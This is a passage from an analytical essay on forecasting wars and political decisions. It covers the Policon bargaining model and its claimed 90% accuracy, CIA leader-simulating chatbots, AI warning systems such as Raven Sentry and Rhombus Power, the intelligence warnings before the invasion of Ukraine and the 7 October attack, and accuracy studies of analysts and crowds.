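An analyst first lays out the possible outcomes on a line from 0 to 100. For the bases, 0 might mean expelling the Americans and 100 renewing their lease in full. Experts on the country then give three numbers for everyone with a say: a position on the line, a capability (how much influence the person could exert) and a salience (how much the person cares about the issue). Capability multiplied by salience gives each person's weight.

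| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| C | 90 | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

The simplest forecast is the weighted median. The weights total 75, so the analyst adds them up, starting from the lowest position, until the running total passes half of that, 37.5. A's weight of 36 falls just short, and adding B's 15 brings the total to 51, so the forecast is B's position, 50. This position would beat any other in a weighted vote. It wins by 39 to 36 against A's position of 20, because C votes with B, and by 51 to 24 against C's position of 90, because A votes with B.

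Now suppose A's salience is 1.0 instead of 0.9. A's weight rises to 40 out of 79, which is more than half, and the forecast drops from 50 to 20, though the weighted average of the positions would only fall from 48 to 47. Few experts could say with confidence whether a foreign minister's interest in an issue was 0.9 or 1.0, yet that difference moves the forecast by 30 points. Analysts can change the inputs one at a time to see which ones shift the forecast like this. Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst who evaluated the model, valued this because it gave analysts a list of political factors to monitor, in effect a set of indicators for one question.

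The full model lets the actors put pressure on one another before they settle. Each actor weighs its options by expected value, the probability of a result multiplied by its value. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, illustrates this with an imaginary armed group. The group values a deal with the government at 100, another attack at 40, and a request for talks that the government ignores or suppresses at 0. If the group thinks there is an even chance that the government will deal, requesting talks is worth 50, so it requests them. If the government then declares that it never negotiates with terrorists, and the group's estimate falls to 30%, requesting talks is worth only 30, so the group attacks again even though its aims have not changed.

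In the bargaining model, an actor's chance of winning a confrontation depends on whom the others would support. If A confronts B, C sides with B, so A has 36 of the 75 units of weight, or roughly a 48% chance of winning. If C confronts B, A sides with B and C's chance is only 32%. B therefore has more to fear from A and might concede some ground to avoid a fight. If B moves to 40, the weighted median also moves to 40, although no expert has changed an estimate. The program repeats the calculation from the new positions until no actor expects to gain by pressing further. The real version also accounts for how strongly bystanders prefer one side and how willing each actor is to take risks.

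Feder also used the forecasts to judge whether leaders would stay in power. A prime minister who loses on a major policy may have to resign, so if C headed the government and the forecast was 50, C would be at risk of losing office. According to Feder, the CIA foresaw the fall of several governments this way.

### Where the 90% comes from

The best-known claim about the model is that it was right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita reports that Feder tested one model of this kind more than 1,200 times during his years at the CIA and found it accurate in 90% of cases. Bueno de Mesquita does not name the model or say how many countries the tests covered. He lists 18 sample questions, taken from Feder and from a 1996 review by the political scientists James Ray and Bruce Russett, that cover about 15 countries. They include who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Mexican government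 would do about official corruption, and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed.

Feder distinguished forecasts that got the direction right from forecasts that predicted the exact outcome, which he called the bull's eye. He applied both standards to Policon and to the analysts who had supplied its numbers.

| | Policon | Analysts who supplied the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction | about 90% | about 90% |
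| Exact outcome | about 60% | about 30% |

The famous 90% is not a reason to use the model, because the analysts did just as well without it. The evidence for Policon is the less quoted comparison of its 60% with the analysts' 30%, along with Feder's finding that the model was right when it and the analysts disagreed. That comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because Policon gives a single number, while an analyst's paragraph may be unclear about which outcome it predicts. The 30% could therefore depend on how strictly Feder read the analysts.

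These figures come from Feder, as reported by Bueno de Mesquita, who developed the model. Feder was not neutral either, since he wanted the intelligence agencies to use such models more. He thought analysts resisted them because they saw their job as writing reports and regarded models as work for "methodologists". Bueno de Mesquita also quotes a private letter from June 1984 in which Charles Buffalano, then DARPA's deputy director of research, called the project one of the most successful in its programme. Buffalano wrote that evaluators had tested the theory on past events and in real time, but the quoted passage contains no scores.

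### Tetlock's objections

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had spent years scoring experts' political forecasts, reviewed the evidence in 2009. He found the record impressive and its author unusual among social scientists for tracking accuracy at all. But he pointed out that a 90% hit rate is no great achievement for someone predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix, and that anyone can predict every war by always predicting war.

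Bueno de Mesquita replied that the CIA's questions were difficult and often controversial. Most of those on the list do look hard, but a guess of "no change" would probably have done quite well on a few, such as what Japan's foreign trade policy would look like. Outsiders can't determine how hard they were, because the CIA has declassified the questions but not the years in which analysts asked them.

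Bueno de Mesquita's answer to the secrecy is that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed journals and books before the outcomes were known. This is a better defence than the CIA figures because anyone can look the forecasts up. For example, a 2009 book whose manuscript he finished in the summer of 2008 predicted that the December 2009 Copenhagen climate summit would fail, which he says went against mainstream opinion. Ray and Russett reviewed the earlier academic forecasts and found them about as reliable as Feder had found the CIA's. But authors choose which forecasts to publish, and Bueno de Mesquita judged the accuracy of the Copenhagen forecast himself.

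Tetlock's more serious objection was that beating individual experts is easy, since averaging their estimates often does it. The model's accuracy might therefore come entirely from pooling the inputs, with the bargaining simulation adding nothing. Testing this requires comparing the model with a plain average of the same inputs.

### Comparisons with a simple average

Robert Thomson and colleagues made such a comparison possible in 2006 with data on 162 disputed issues in the European Union. Experts had estimated each government's position, influence and salience, and the researchers ran a range of bargaining models on the same numbers. Christopher Achen evaluated the results and found that the weighted average of the starting positions did about as well as any of the models, or better. In the example above, this method would predict 48 without modeling any bargaining.

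Bueno de Mesquita acknowledged that rival models had done better than his in the 2006 test. He had since built a newer model that adds a fourth number for each actor, flexibility, meaning readiness to compromise rather than hold out and lose. He ran it on the 162 issues and on a separate set of nine for which experts had estimated flexibility. The table gives the average error in points on the 100-point scale.

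| EU issues | Newer model | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| The 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Separate set of nine | 8.9 | 11.8 | 29.4 |

Over all 162 issues, the newer model and the simple average were equally accurate. The model did better on the two smaller sets, which Bueno de Mesquita considered a fairer test because his model assumes hard bargaining, while EU governments usually cooperate. That reason is sensible, but he picked the 37 issues after the outcomes were known. The 2.5-point gap could also easily be due to chance, since errors on single issues vary by about 25 points.

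The nine issues are more revealing because the model's advantage on them depended entirely on the experts' knowledge of who would compromise. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' flexibility estimates with a neutral 50 for every government, the model's average error rose from 8.9 to 21.9, nearly twice that of the simple average. This supports the suspicion that the model's accuracy comes mostly from the experts' inputs, though the model did use their knowledge to forecast better than an average that ignored it.

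He also compared the newer model with a forecast of no change. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. In the 1980s its average error was 16% of the scale, compared with 8% for the no-change forecast. The model was more accurate in later years, with an error of 20% compared with 26% in the 1990s, and 19% compared with 29% from 2001 to 2008.

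This was a backtest, and the model's lead began with the spread of democracy after the Cold War. Bueno de Mesquita measured each country's influence by the size of its economy, and most of the largest economies in 1980 were democracies. That is probably why the model predicted that other countries would move towards them, so a forecaster who had simply assumed that the world would become more democratic might have done as well.

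### Game theorists and role-players

Policon is based on game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when they anticipate one another's choices. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested how well game theorists could predict decisions. He gave them descriptions of six real disputes, including a nurses' strike over pay and a protest by artists over government support, and asked which of several decisions the parties had made. Other participants, mostly students, answered the same questions using unaided judgement. Another 933 people acted out the disputes in groups, and Green counted the decision each group reached as its forecast.

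The game theorists' forecasts were correct 37% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgement and 64% for role-play. Random guessing would have scored 27%. The game theorists' advantage came from a single case, about a company's policy on a drug called Panalba.

| Share of forecasts correct | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panalba | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
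| Average of the other five disputes | 28% | 27% | 28% | 61% |

Green suggested that Panalba suited the game theorists because the people in it acted out of calculated self-interest. In the other disputes, people with a continuing relationship dealt with each other face to face. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the test to eight conflicts. The game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32%, and role-players 62%.

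These results don't refute Policon, because the 21 game theorists in the first study had no program or panel of country experts and spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Green also had economics students rate the theorists' explanations for signs that they had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. The results do suggest that acting out a conflict can capture something that even specialists miss when they reason about it from outside.

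### Chatbots that imitate foreign leaders

The CIA has since built a chatbot that simulates foreign leaders. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* report from January of that year, describes the tool, which the agency developed over the previous two years. CIA analysts have long combined secret intelligence with public information to profile foreign leaders and predict what they will do. The chatbot lets them question virtual presidents and prime ministers.

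Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, called the chatbot tool "a fantastic example" of an app that the CIA could put into use quickly and cheaply. He was praising how the CIA had built it. The article has no figure for how often a virtual leader's answers matched what the real one did. It also doesn't name the leaders or give an example of an analyst changing a judgement after a conversation with a chatbot. Feder's method would suit the chatbots. The CIA could put the same questions to its analysts and a chatbot before a leader decides, then count exactly right answers separately from those that were only roughly right.

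John Ratcliffe, President-elect Trump's nominee for CIA director, said at his confirmation hearing that he would expand the agency's technology work. In December 2025, the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published an article on Snow Globe, a multi-player AI system that people had worked with in war games. Researchers have also tested how well language models predict an opponent's moves in simulated crises.

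Green's results for role-play don't transfer easily to a virtual leader. His role-players argued with people playing the other parts, and the outcome of the argument was the forecast. An analyst questioning a virtual president hears only the president, without the pressure from generals, rivals and foreign governments that Policon is designed to model. Policon's users can also see and change every number that went into a forecast. A chatbot's user can rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes, but cannot easily trace an answer to the evidence behind it.

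The chatbots' accuracy depends heavily on their source material, which the article does not describe. Leaders make speeches to persuade people, and sometimes to deceive them. A chatbot imitating Anwar Sadat, built from Egypt's public announcements in early October 1973, would have told Israeli analysts that he was sending 20,000 reservists home when Egypt was about to attack Israel.

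## Warnings of attack in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Israel

Policon and the CIA's chatbots start from what a leader wants, but most warnings of attack are based on things observers can detect, such as troop movements, supplies and intercepted messages. Computers now help to collect and sort this material, and several companies say their AI systems have used it to make accurate predictions. The public evidence for those predictions is much weaker than the evidence for some forecasts that people made.

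### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

From 2019 to 2021 the US military used an AI system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks. These tactical warnings were easier to check than forecasts of war, because the Taliban attacked often and the system's users could compare many predictions with outcomes within months. The work ended when American forces left Afghanistan in August 2021.

Thomas Spahr wrote in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* in 2024 that the system was about 70% accurate. The value of that figure depends on what it measures. If 70% of the system's warnings came true, commanders could have acted on most of them. If the system instead classified 70% of places correctly as attacked or quiet, most of its warnings may still have been false, as they were with the task force's 80% accurate model.

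According to Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company that was also Gradient's client, built Raven Sentry. If so, two of the best-known successes come from one company. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites Raven Sentry and Rhombus's reported prediction of the invasion of Ukraine as demonstrations of what AI could offer, and its references for both are news articles.

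In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who commanded US forces in Afghanistan and now advises Rhombus, gave an example of the clues such systems might use. Afghan farmers had little refrigeration, so traders trucked grapes and pomegranates to Pakistan for storage and later trucked them back. Taliban checkpoints took bribes along the way, which raised market prices. Criminals ran some checkpoints too, so a rise in the price of grapes could also mean more ordinary extortion.

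### What the American warning on Ukraine rested on

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. US agencies had told the White House the previous October that a major attack was likely. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) attributes this success to good sources and the established method of watching for indicators, and does not credit a forecasting model.

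American officials said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained its plans in detail. Former intelligence officials who spoke to The Intercept (2022) doubted that the United States could read Putin's own messages, and thought it more likely that American agencies had intercepted communications at lower levels. The operation was so large that each order had to be passed on to more officials, which made the plan hard to keep secret.

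The military preparations were easier to see. By December 2021 US officials counted 70,000 Russian troops near Ukraine and expected up to 175,000. Units that had gone to Belarus for a big exercise, Zapad-21, stayed afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. Satellite images showed the arrival of support units needed for a long operation. Analysts also noticed Russia moving medical supplies, including blood, towards the border.

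Blood drives had misled the KGB in Project RYAN, but an army seldom sends blood to a border where it has no plans to fight. In 2022, the blood Russia sent to the Ukrainian border was also consistent with the ammunition, the troops who had not gone home and the intercepted plans.

The warning was less precise about timing. Officials thought an attack on 20 January likely, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February, but Russia did not attack on either date. In December the White House had said that Putin had not yet made a decision, and less than a week before the attack Biden said he was "convinced" it would happen. Gustafson and colleagues think the agencies were right that Putin would decide late. Grabo had pointed out that once troops are in position, a government can wait until hours before an attack to order it, so an analyst who names a date weeks in advance may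 be predicting a decision that nobody has made yet.

The United States and Britain also published much of their intelligence. In January 2022 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, accused Russian intelligence of recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Gustafson and colleagues call this approach "prebuttal", which means exposing a false story before an opponent can tell it. It worked because the predictions came true. They warn that publishing weaker intelligence could use up the trust that prebuttal earned, and quote an official who thought the information did not have to be solid.

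Publicizing the warning did not stop Putin from invading, and people disagree about what else it achieved. Gustafson and colleagues credit it with giving Britain and the United States time to arm Ukraine and win over doubtful allies. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, is more critical, noting that the harshest sanctions and most of the weapons came only after the invasion. The writer blames incentives, because an official who acts on a false warning suffers visible consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread among many people. The writer also notes that no single office is responsible for turning a warning into action.

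Both accounts can be right, since some weapons arrived in time and many more could have.

### Allies who saw the same troops

France, Germany and Ukraine also knew about the build-up, but their leaders or intelligence services doubted that Putin would invade.

French military intelligence had followed the Russian deployments since the Zapad exercise. Its analysts judged that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected any attack to wait for better weather. They accepted the American view only on the evening before the invasion, after allies sent them more intelligence. The head of the service later lost his job.

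The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to, and that thousands of scenarios were still possible. The White House had said something similar in December. Shortly before the invasion, however, Kahl reportedly told the CIA's director that it would not happen. He was in Kyiv for talks when Russia invaded, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

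Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also thought that an invasion would be irrational. Talk of war was hurting the economy, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion, which gave him another reason to play down the danger. His military planners expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. As a result, Russian forces there outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one at the start.

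*Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a review of forecasts published between late 2021 and the invasion, found that many and perhaps most outside experts made the same mistake as the French. They thought a full-scale attack unlikely, usually because Russia stood to lose so much. The researchers had thought so too.

Their explanation can be put in terms of expected value, which Policon also uses. Suppose that success in Ukraine is worth 100 to a leader, failure is worth −100 and staying out is worth 0. An analyst who thinks the chance of success is 30% values the invasion at −40 (30 − 70) and predicts that the leader will stay out. If the leader believes the chance is 70%, the same calculation gives +40, and he invades. An analyst who judges the war correctly can therefore still mispredict the decision, because it depends on what the leader believes.

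There is good evidence that Putin's beliefs were wrong. Russian troops packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. The government left large reserves in Western institutions, where sanctions froze them, and the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such measures. The review calls this "misplaced certainty" and adds a second factor, a growing willingness to take risks. The Russian government had taken steadily larger gambles in Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014 and then Ukraine as a whole.

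Analysts had reason to consider how much an invasion would harm Russia. Before 2022 there was plenty of evidence that Russia cared about such harm and little that it would misjudge the harm so badly. But an analyst who finds that an attack would be a blunder also needs to ask whether the leader knows it.

The intelligence services that correctly judged Russia's intent to invade Ukraine were wrong about how the war would go. US analysts believed Kyiv could easily fall, and Ukrainian officials recall hearing that the country would be conquered in four or five days. Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called that "a bad assessment". French analysts misjudged Putin's intent but correctly expected heavy Russian losses. By August 2023 US officials put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

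The two mistakes may be connected. Someone who expects a quick Russian victory will find an invasion more plausible than someone who expects a disaster will, since the expectation of a quick victory would also tempt Putin.

### What statistical models and crowds predicted

ViEWS made no forecast for Ukraine. It had published forecasts for Africa since 2018 and the Middle East since 2021, and still covered only those regions in its technical report of May 2022. The choice was reasonable, since the countries covered had accounted for about 90% of the world's conflict deaths over the previous 20 years.

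Wider coverage might not have helped much. Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, so a model could have correctly forecast armed conflict there in 2022 without giving any warning of an invasion. The data were also poorly suited to wars between states. The French magazine La Vie des idées notes that PRIO's dataset recorded Russia's 2008 intervention in Georgia as a civil war, and that a German index rated the dispute between Russia and Ukraine "non-violent", at 2 on a scale of 5.

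There is better evidence that news-based methods picked up signs of conflict, but only in hindsight. The developers of ConflictForecast, which looks for shifts in news topics, found a surge in Russian discussion of conflict several months before the seizure of Crimea in 2014. They found another in April 2023, two months before the Wagner mercenary group mutinied, and one of them told The National that it might have been a signal. It might equally have reflected the war in Ukraine, which Russian media were already covering. Davlikanova and Kompantseva found markers of the invasion of Ukraine in American and British media from the year before, although few think-tank analysts had foreseen the war. These findings don't show how often the same markers appear when no attack follows.

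The forecasting site Metaculus has a record of crowd forecasts on whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. Members of the public estimate probabilities for questions with fixed rules, and the site combines their estimates. The forecasts below come from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), and the official statements come from Gustafson and colleagues.

| Date | Metaculus forecast | Official warnings at about that time |
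|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | Putin has not yet decided |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | Attack likely on 20 January |
| 12 February 2022 | 65% | Attack possible on 16 February |
| 19 February 2022 | 75% | Biden "convinced" that Russia will attack within days |
| 22 February 2022 | 89% | Blinken cancels talks with Lavrov |

Metaculus described this as a steady rise, but there seems to have been a dip that the five dates don't show. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*, a comparison published days after the invasion, gives the site's forecast as 44% at the end of January, eight points lower than on 18 January. The forecast may have fallen because the attack predicted for 20 January did not happen.

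RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), another public record, opened on 10 December 2021. A "yes" required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, including the separatist areas but not Crimea. Its 174 forecasters put the probability at 89% by the end. Other crowds did worse. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, stood at 36% on 14 February and had barely reached 50% when the war began. Astral Codex Ten also thought that Metaculus had done better than the "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, but cautioned that the questions differed in wording and end date.

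These were real forecasts with dates and rules, and by mid-January the Metaculus crowd thought an invasion more likely than not, when many commentators did not. But the crowds were probably not an independent source of warning. The RAND question began with a summary of a US intelligence report about the 175,000 troops, so forecasters were partly estimating how much to trust US intelligence. Richard Hanania, a commentator who put the chance of an invasion at 65% on 2 February, said he had concluded that US intelligence was probably right.

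Like the agencies, the Metaculus crowd underestimated Ukrainian resistance. On the first day of the war it gave Kyiv up to a 90% chance of falling to Russia by 1 April, and a few days later the figure was still 69%, but Kyiv held. Astral Codex Ten also found individual pundits who were right about either the invasion or the resistance but wrong about the other. The strategist Edward Luttwak foresaw that Russia would struggle but insisted it wouldn't invade, while Hanania and the Russian nationalist Anatoly Karlin foresaw the invasion but expected little resistance.

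### The claims of Rhombus Power

An Associated Press report, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024), states that the company Rhombus used AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty, for an unnamed US government client.

If Rhombus did put the chance of invasion at 80% in late October 2021, four months before it began, it beat every public forecast from the period. The squared difference between its forecast and the outcome would be 0.04, against 0.42 for Metaculus in mid-December. The company's software, using only public and commercial data, would also have reached the same conclusion as the US agencies at about the same time.

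There seems to be no published version of the forecast that gives its original date, the definition of invasion it used, or the probabilities the system gave to other possible attacks that autumn, so an outsider cannot check the claim. Rhombus's chief executive, Anshu Roy, described the work to The National in July 2023, seventeen months after the invasion, without giving a number. He said that the system had detected unusual activity at certain strategic places, identified important people there and examined their purchases, and that these people were acting as if they were preparing "for the long haul". That is evidence of preparation, which many others had seen by then, but it does not explain how the system arrived at an 80% chance that Putin would attack.

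The claim has spread anyway. Balakrishnan and colleagues call Rhombus's prediction "reportedly accurate" and cite reports of commercial successes over Ukraine as one reason governments are increasingly interested in such tools. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, McChrystal wrote in *Foreign Policy* that Rhombus had predicted the invasion better than the US national security apparatus. In October, US agencies were briefing the White House on a likely attack, so it is unclear how much better Rhombus's prediction was.

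Rhombus has also won a $200 million contract from the US Air Force. The New Republic reports that one of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. At nearly 90 predictions a day, most must have concerned fairly routine events, and the score means little without knowing how often a guess of "same as yesterday" would have been right. A system could score well by predicting that a certain airbase will be busy tomorrow, yet be useless for warning of war.

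The company's officials told *Politico* that they had helped calm hostilities between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was harmless, when others could have mistaken it for preparations to use nuclear weapons. This would be a valuable use of such a system, but it is hard to verify because when it succeeds, nothing happens that could be counted.

The Cipher Brief's essayist makes a similar claim for human analysts. He writes that the corporate intelligence team he led predicted the start of the war to within the correct 24 hours, and that the company moved its people in time. The *Wall Street Journal* described the team's work on its front page in December 2022, ten months after the war began. That is better support than Rhombus has offered, but the forecast itself is still not public.

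### Israel in October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli army's inquiries later traced much of the failure to a belief that Hamas was deterred. The Cipher Brief's essay lists the attack among cases where signals accumulated but the response did not change.

This is the reverse of the error in Project RYAN, in which KGB headquarters treated ordinary events as strong evidence of an attack. An analyst who is sure that an enemy is deterred dismisses real evidence as ordinary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a large attack is 1% and that three independent signs appear, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds by 27, which raises the chance to about 21%. An analyst who explains each sign as routine training or bluster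 stays at 1%. More signs of the same kind would not raise the estimate, because the analyst already has an explanation for them.

Israel guarded the Gaza border with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. Some critics argue that this technology contributed to the failure by making commanders complacent and letting them keep fewer soldiers there. Others answer that the system, and the people watching its screens, did pick up signs of preparation, which senior officers discounted. The first explanation is a form of automation bias, in which people trust a machine to catch whatever matters. In the second, the fault lay in human judgement, which better sensors would not have corrected. Both may be partly right, since a commander who believes the enemy is deterred has less reason to question whether the fence would hold.

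### No reliable prediction of flashpoints

The study by Balakrishnan and colleagues was a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of research and interviewed officials, academics and companies in both countries. In April 2025 they concluded that no AI system could predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably and consistently. They sorted the available models by what they produce and how far ahead they forecast.

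| Output | Usual time window |
|---|---|
| Score for a country's political instability | Years |
| Result of an expected event, such as an election | Weeks to months |
| Location of particular events, such as troop movements | Days to weeks |

The long-range scores often repeat what people already know. The study observes, for example, that few policymakers need a model to learn that Niger is less stable than Denmark. The models that give locations are more specific, but their developers usually apply them to small areas already under close watch, such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

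Balakrishnan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is a shortage of data. A cyclone is an extreme version of an ordinary storm, so weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but a war is much less like an ordinary quarrel between governments. Most collections of conflict data hold at most a few hundred cases with enough detail, and the researchers would like tens of thousands. The second reason is that events depend on individual people's decisions. Leaders may act on impulse or deceive, and someone no agency was watching can set off a crisis, as happened when a Tunisian fruit seller's death led to the Arab uprisings.

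Some people interviewed for the study doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict begins. According to the study, AI is more promising for tracking signs of risk across more data than analysts can read, and for quickly working out what might follow a shock that has already happened. It compares this with tracking the dry wood and the likely path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike a match. It recommends starting with better data, then giving analysts a set of separate models whose results they can compare, and only later attempting one large simulation.

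The finding is an informed judgement based on interviews and a review of research, not a test. It is also dated, because AI systems have improved a great deal since April 2025, and Balakrishnan and colleagues expected that much more capable systems could change the finding within a few years. Better systems should help most with reading and combining evidence, but they would not increase the number of wars to learn from.

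*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that keeping humans in control of machines may not be enough if warnings arrive faster than people can understand them. Its example is China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which led governments across the region to watch for escalation. A system that detects every ship and aircraft within minutes gives officials more to react to but no more time to work out whether they are seeing an exercise.

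### Chinese firms and the war with Iran

The same gap between seeing forces and knowing their purpose affects claims Chinese companies made in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, published about five weeks into the war, describes firms that use AI to combine satellite images, flight data and shipping data. One of them, MizarVision of Hangzhou, was the source of widely shared images of the American build-up before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The images showed two aircraft carrier groups in transit and the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

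Another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had located more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft between late January and early February. It also released, and later deleted, what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers during the first strikes.

US officials and former analysts doubted that any such firm could intercept the communications of stealth aircraft. They took the general trend more seriously, and one official was concerned about the firms' intent even if they did not yet have the capability. The satellite tracking is more believable than the recording, because carriers and parked aircraft are hard to hide from commercial satellites. MizarVision does not disclose where it gets its images, and two American satellite companies, Vantor and Planet Labs, denied supplying the firm.

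MizarVision also claims on its website that it tracked the American build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". But the operation surprised Beijing, and analysts took this as a sign that the firms were overstating their abilities. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that Chinese intelligence was under pressure afterwards and that publicity from private companies was one way to respond.

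The two facts are compatible. A company could have followed the ships for months and the Chinese government could still have been surprised, just as French intelligence followed the Russian army for months in 2021 and 2022 and was still surprised by the invasion. The newspaper reports no forecast, with a date and a probability, that the United States would attack Venezuela or Iran.

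## Forecasting tournaments among analysts, crowds and language models

Researchers have tested human forecasters much more thoroughly than anyone has tested the systems of Rhombus Power or the Chinese firms, and the human forecasters' results are the natural standard for judging a machine.

### Analysts and officials

The best record for working intelligence analysts comes from Canada, where one strategic intelligence unit assigned numerical probabilities to its forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from the unit's reports between March 2005 and December 2011 and had subject experts determine the outcomes. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

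The forecasts had an AUC of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.074. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240, which implies that the events happened in about 40% or 60% of cases, much more often than coups or invasions do.

If anything, the analysts were too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they had estimated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because they had the most to lose from a confident mistake there.

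Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by raising the odds of every forecast to the power of 2.2, which turns a 75% forecast (odds of 3 to 1) into 92% (about 11 to 1). The correction cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.2, but they chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts. A simplified version that kept to the unit's own scale turned every 90% into 100%, a reckless level of certainty to give a government about an attack.

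About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and roughly 16% of forecasts used words such as "could" in place of a number, so these could not be scored. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% probabilities would have raised the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good.

These results look far better than those of Tetlock's earlier study of 284 political experts, who made about 29,000 predictions and tended to be overconfident. Forecasts by the best of those experts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76%. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that the two studies weren't comparable. That seems fair, since Tetlock's experts answered his questions while the Canadian analysts chose what to forecast. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up to the Canadian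 work covering 3,622 forecasts, again found good calibration and too much caution, and found no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite bias in a much larger group. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly all of them students at four defence colleges. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

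Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit.

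Friedman gave a random subset of participants a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. The training helped, but both groups would have done better by always answering 50%.

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. For example, half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. A warning office that asks only about an attack, as the KGB did, may therefore get a higher estimate than one that also asks analysts for the chance of an exercise or a bluff.

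The two bodies of evidence measure different things. Friedman's officials gave quick answers, often outside their own field, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition. The Canadian analysts had time, sources and specialist knowledge, and their forecasts went into reports for policymakers. Intuition still matters in a crisis, when officials may have little else to rely on.

Few governments know which of the two patterns their own analysts follow. Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021).

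### The ACE tournament and the Good Judgment Project

IARPA, which also funded EMBERS, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme from 2010 to 2015. Five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities from groups of people. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, on topics ranging from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Each team's Brier score covered every day a question was open, so a team that moved towards the right answer early did better than one that waited.

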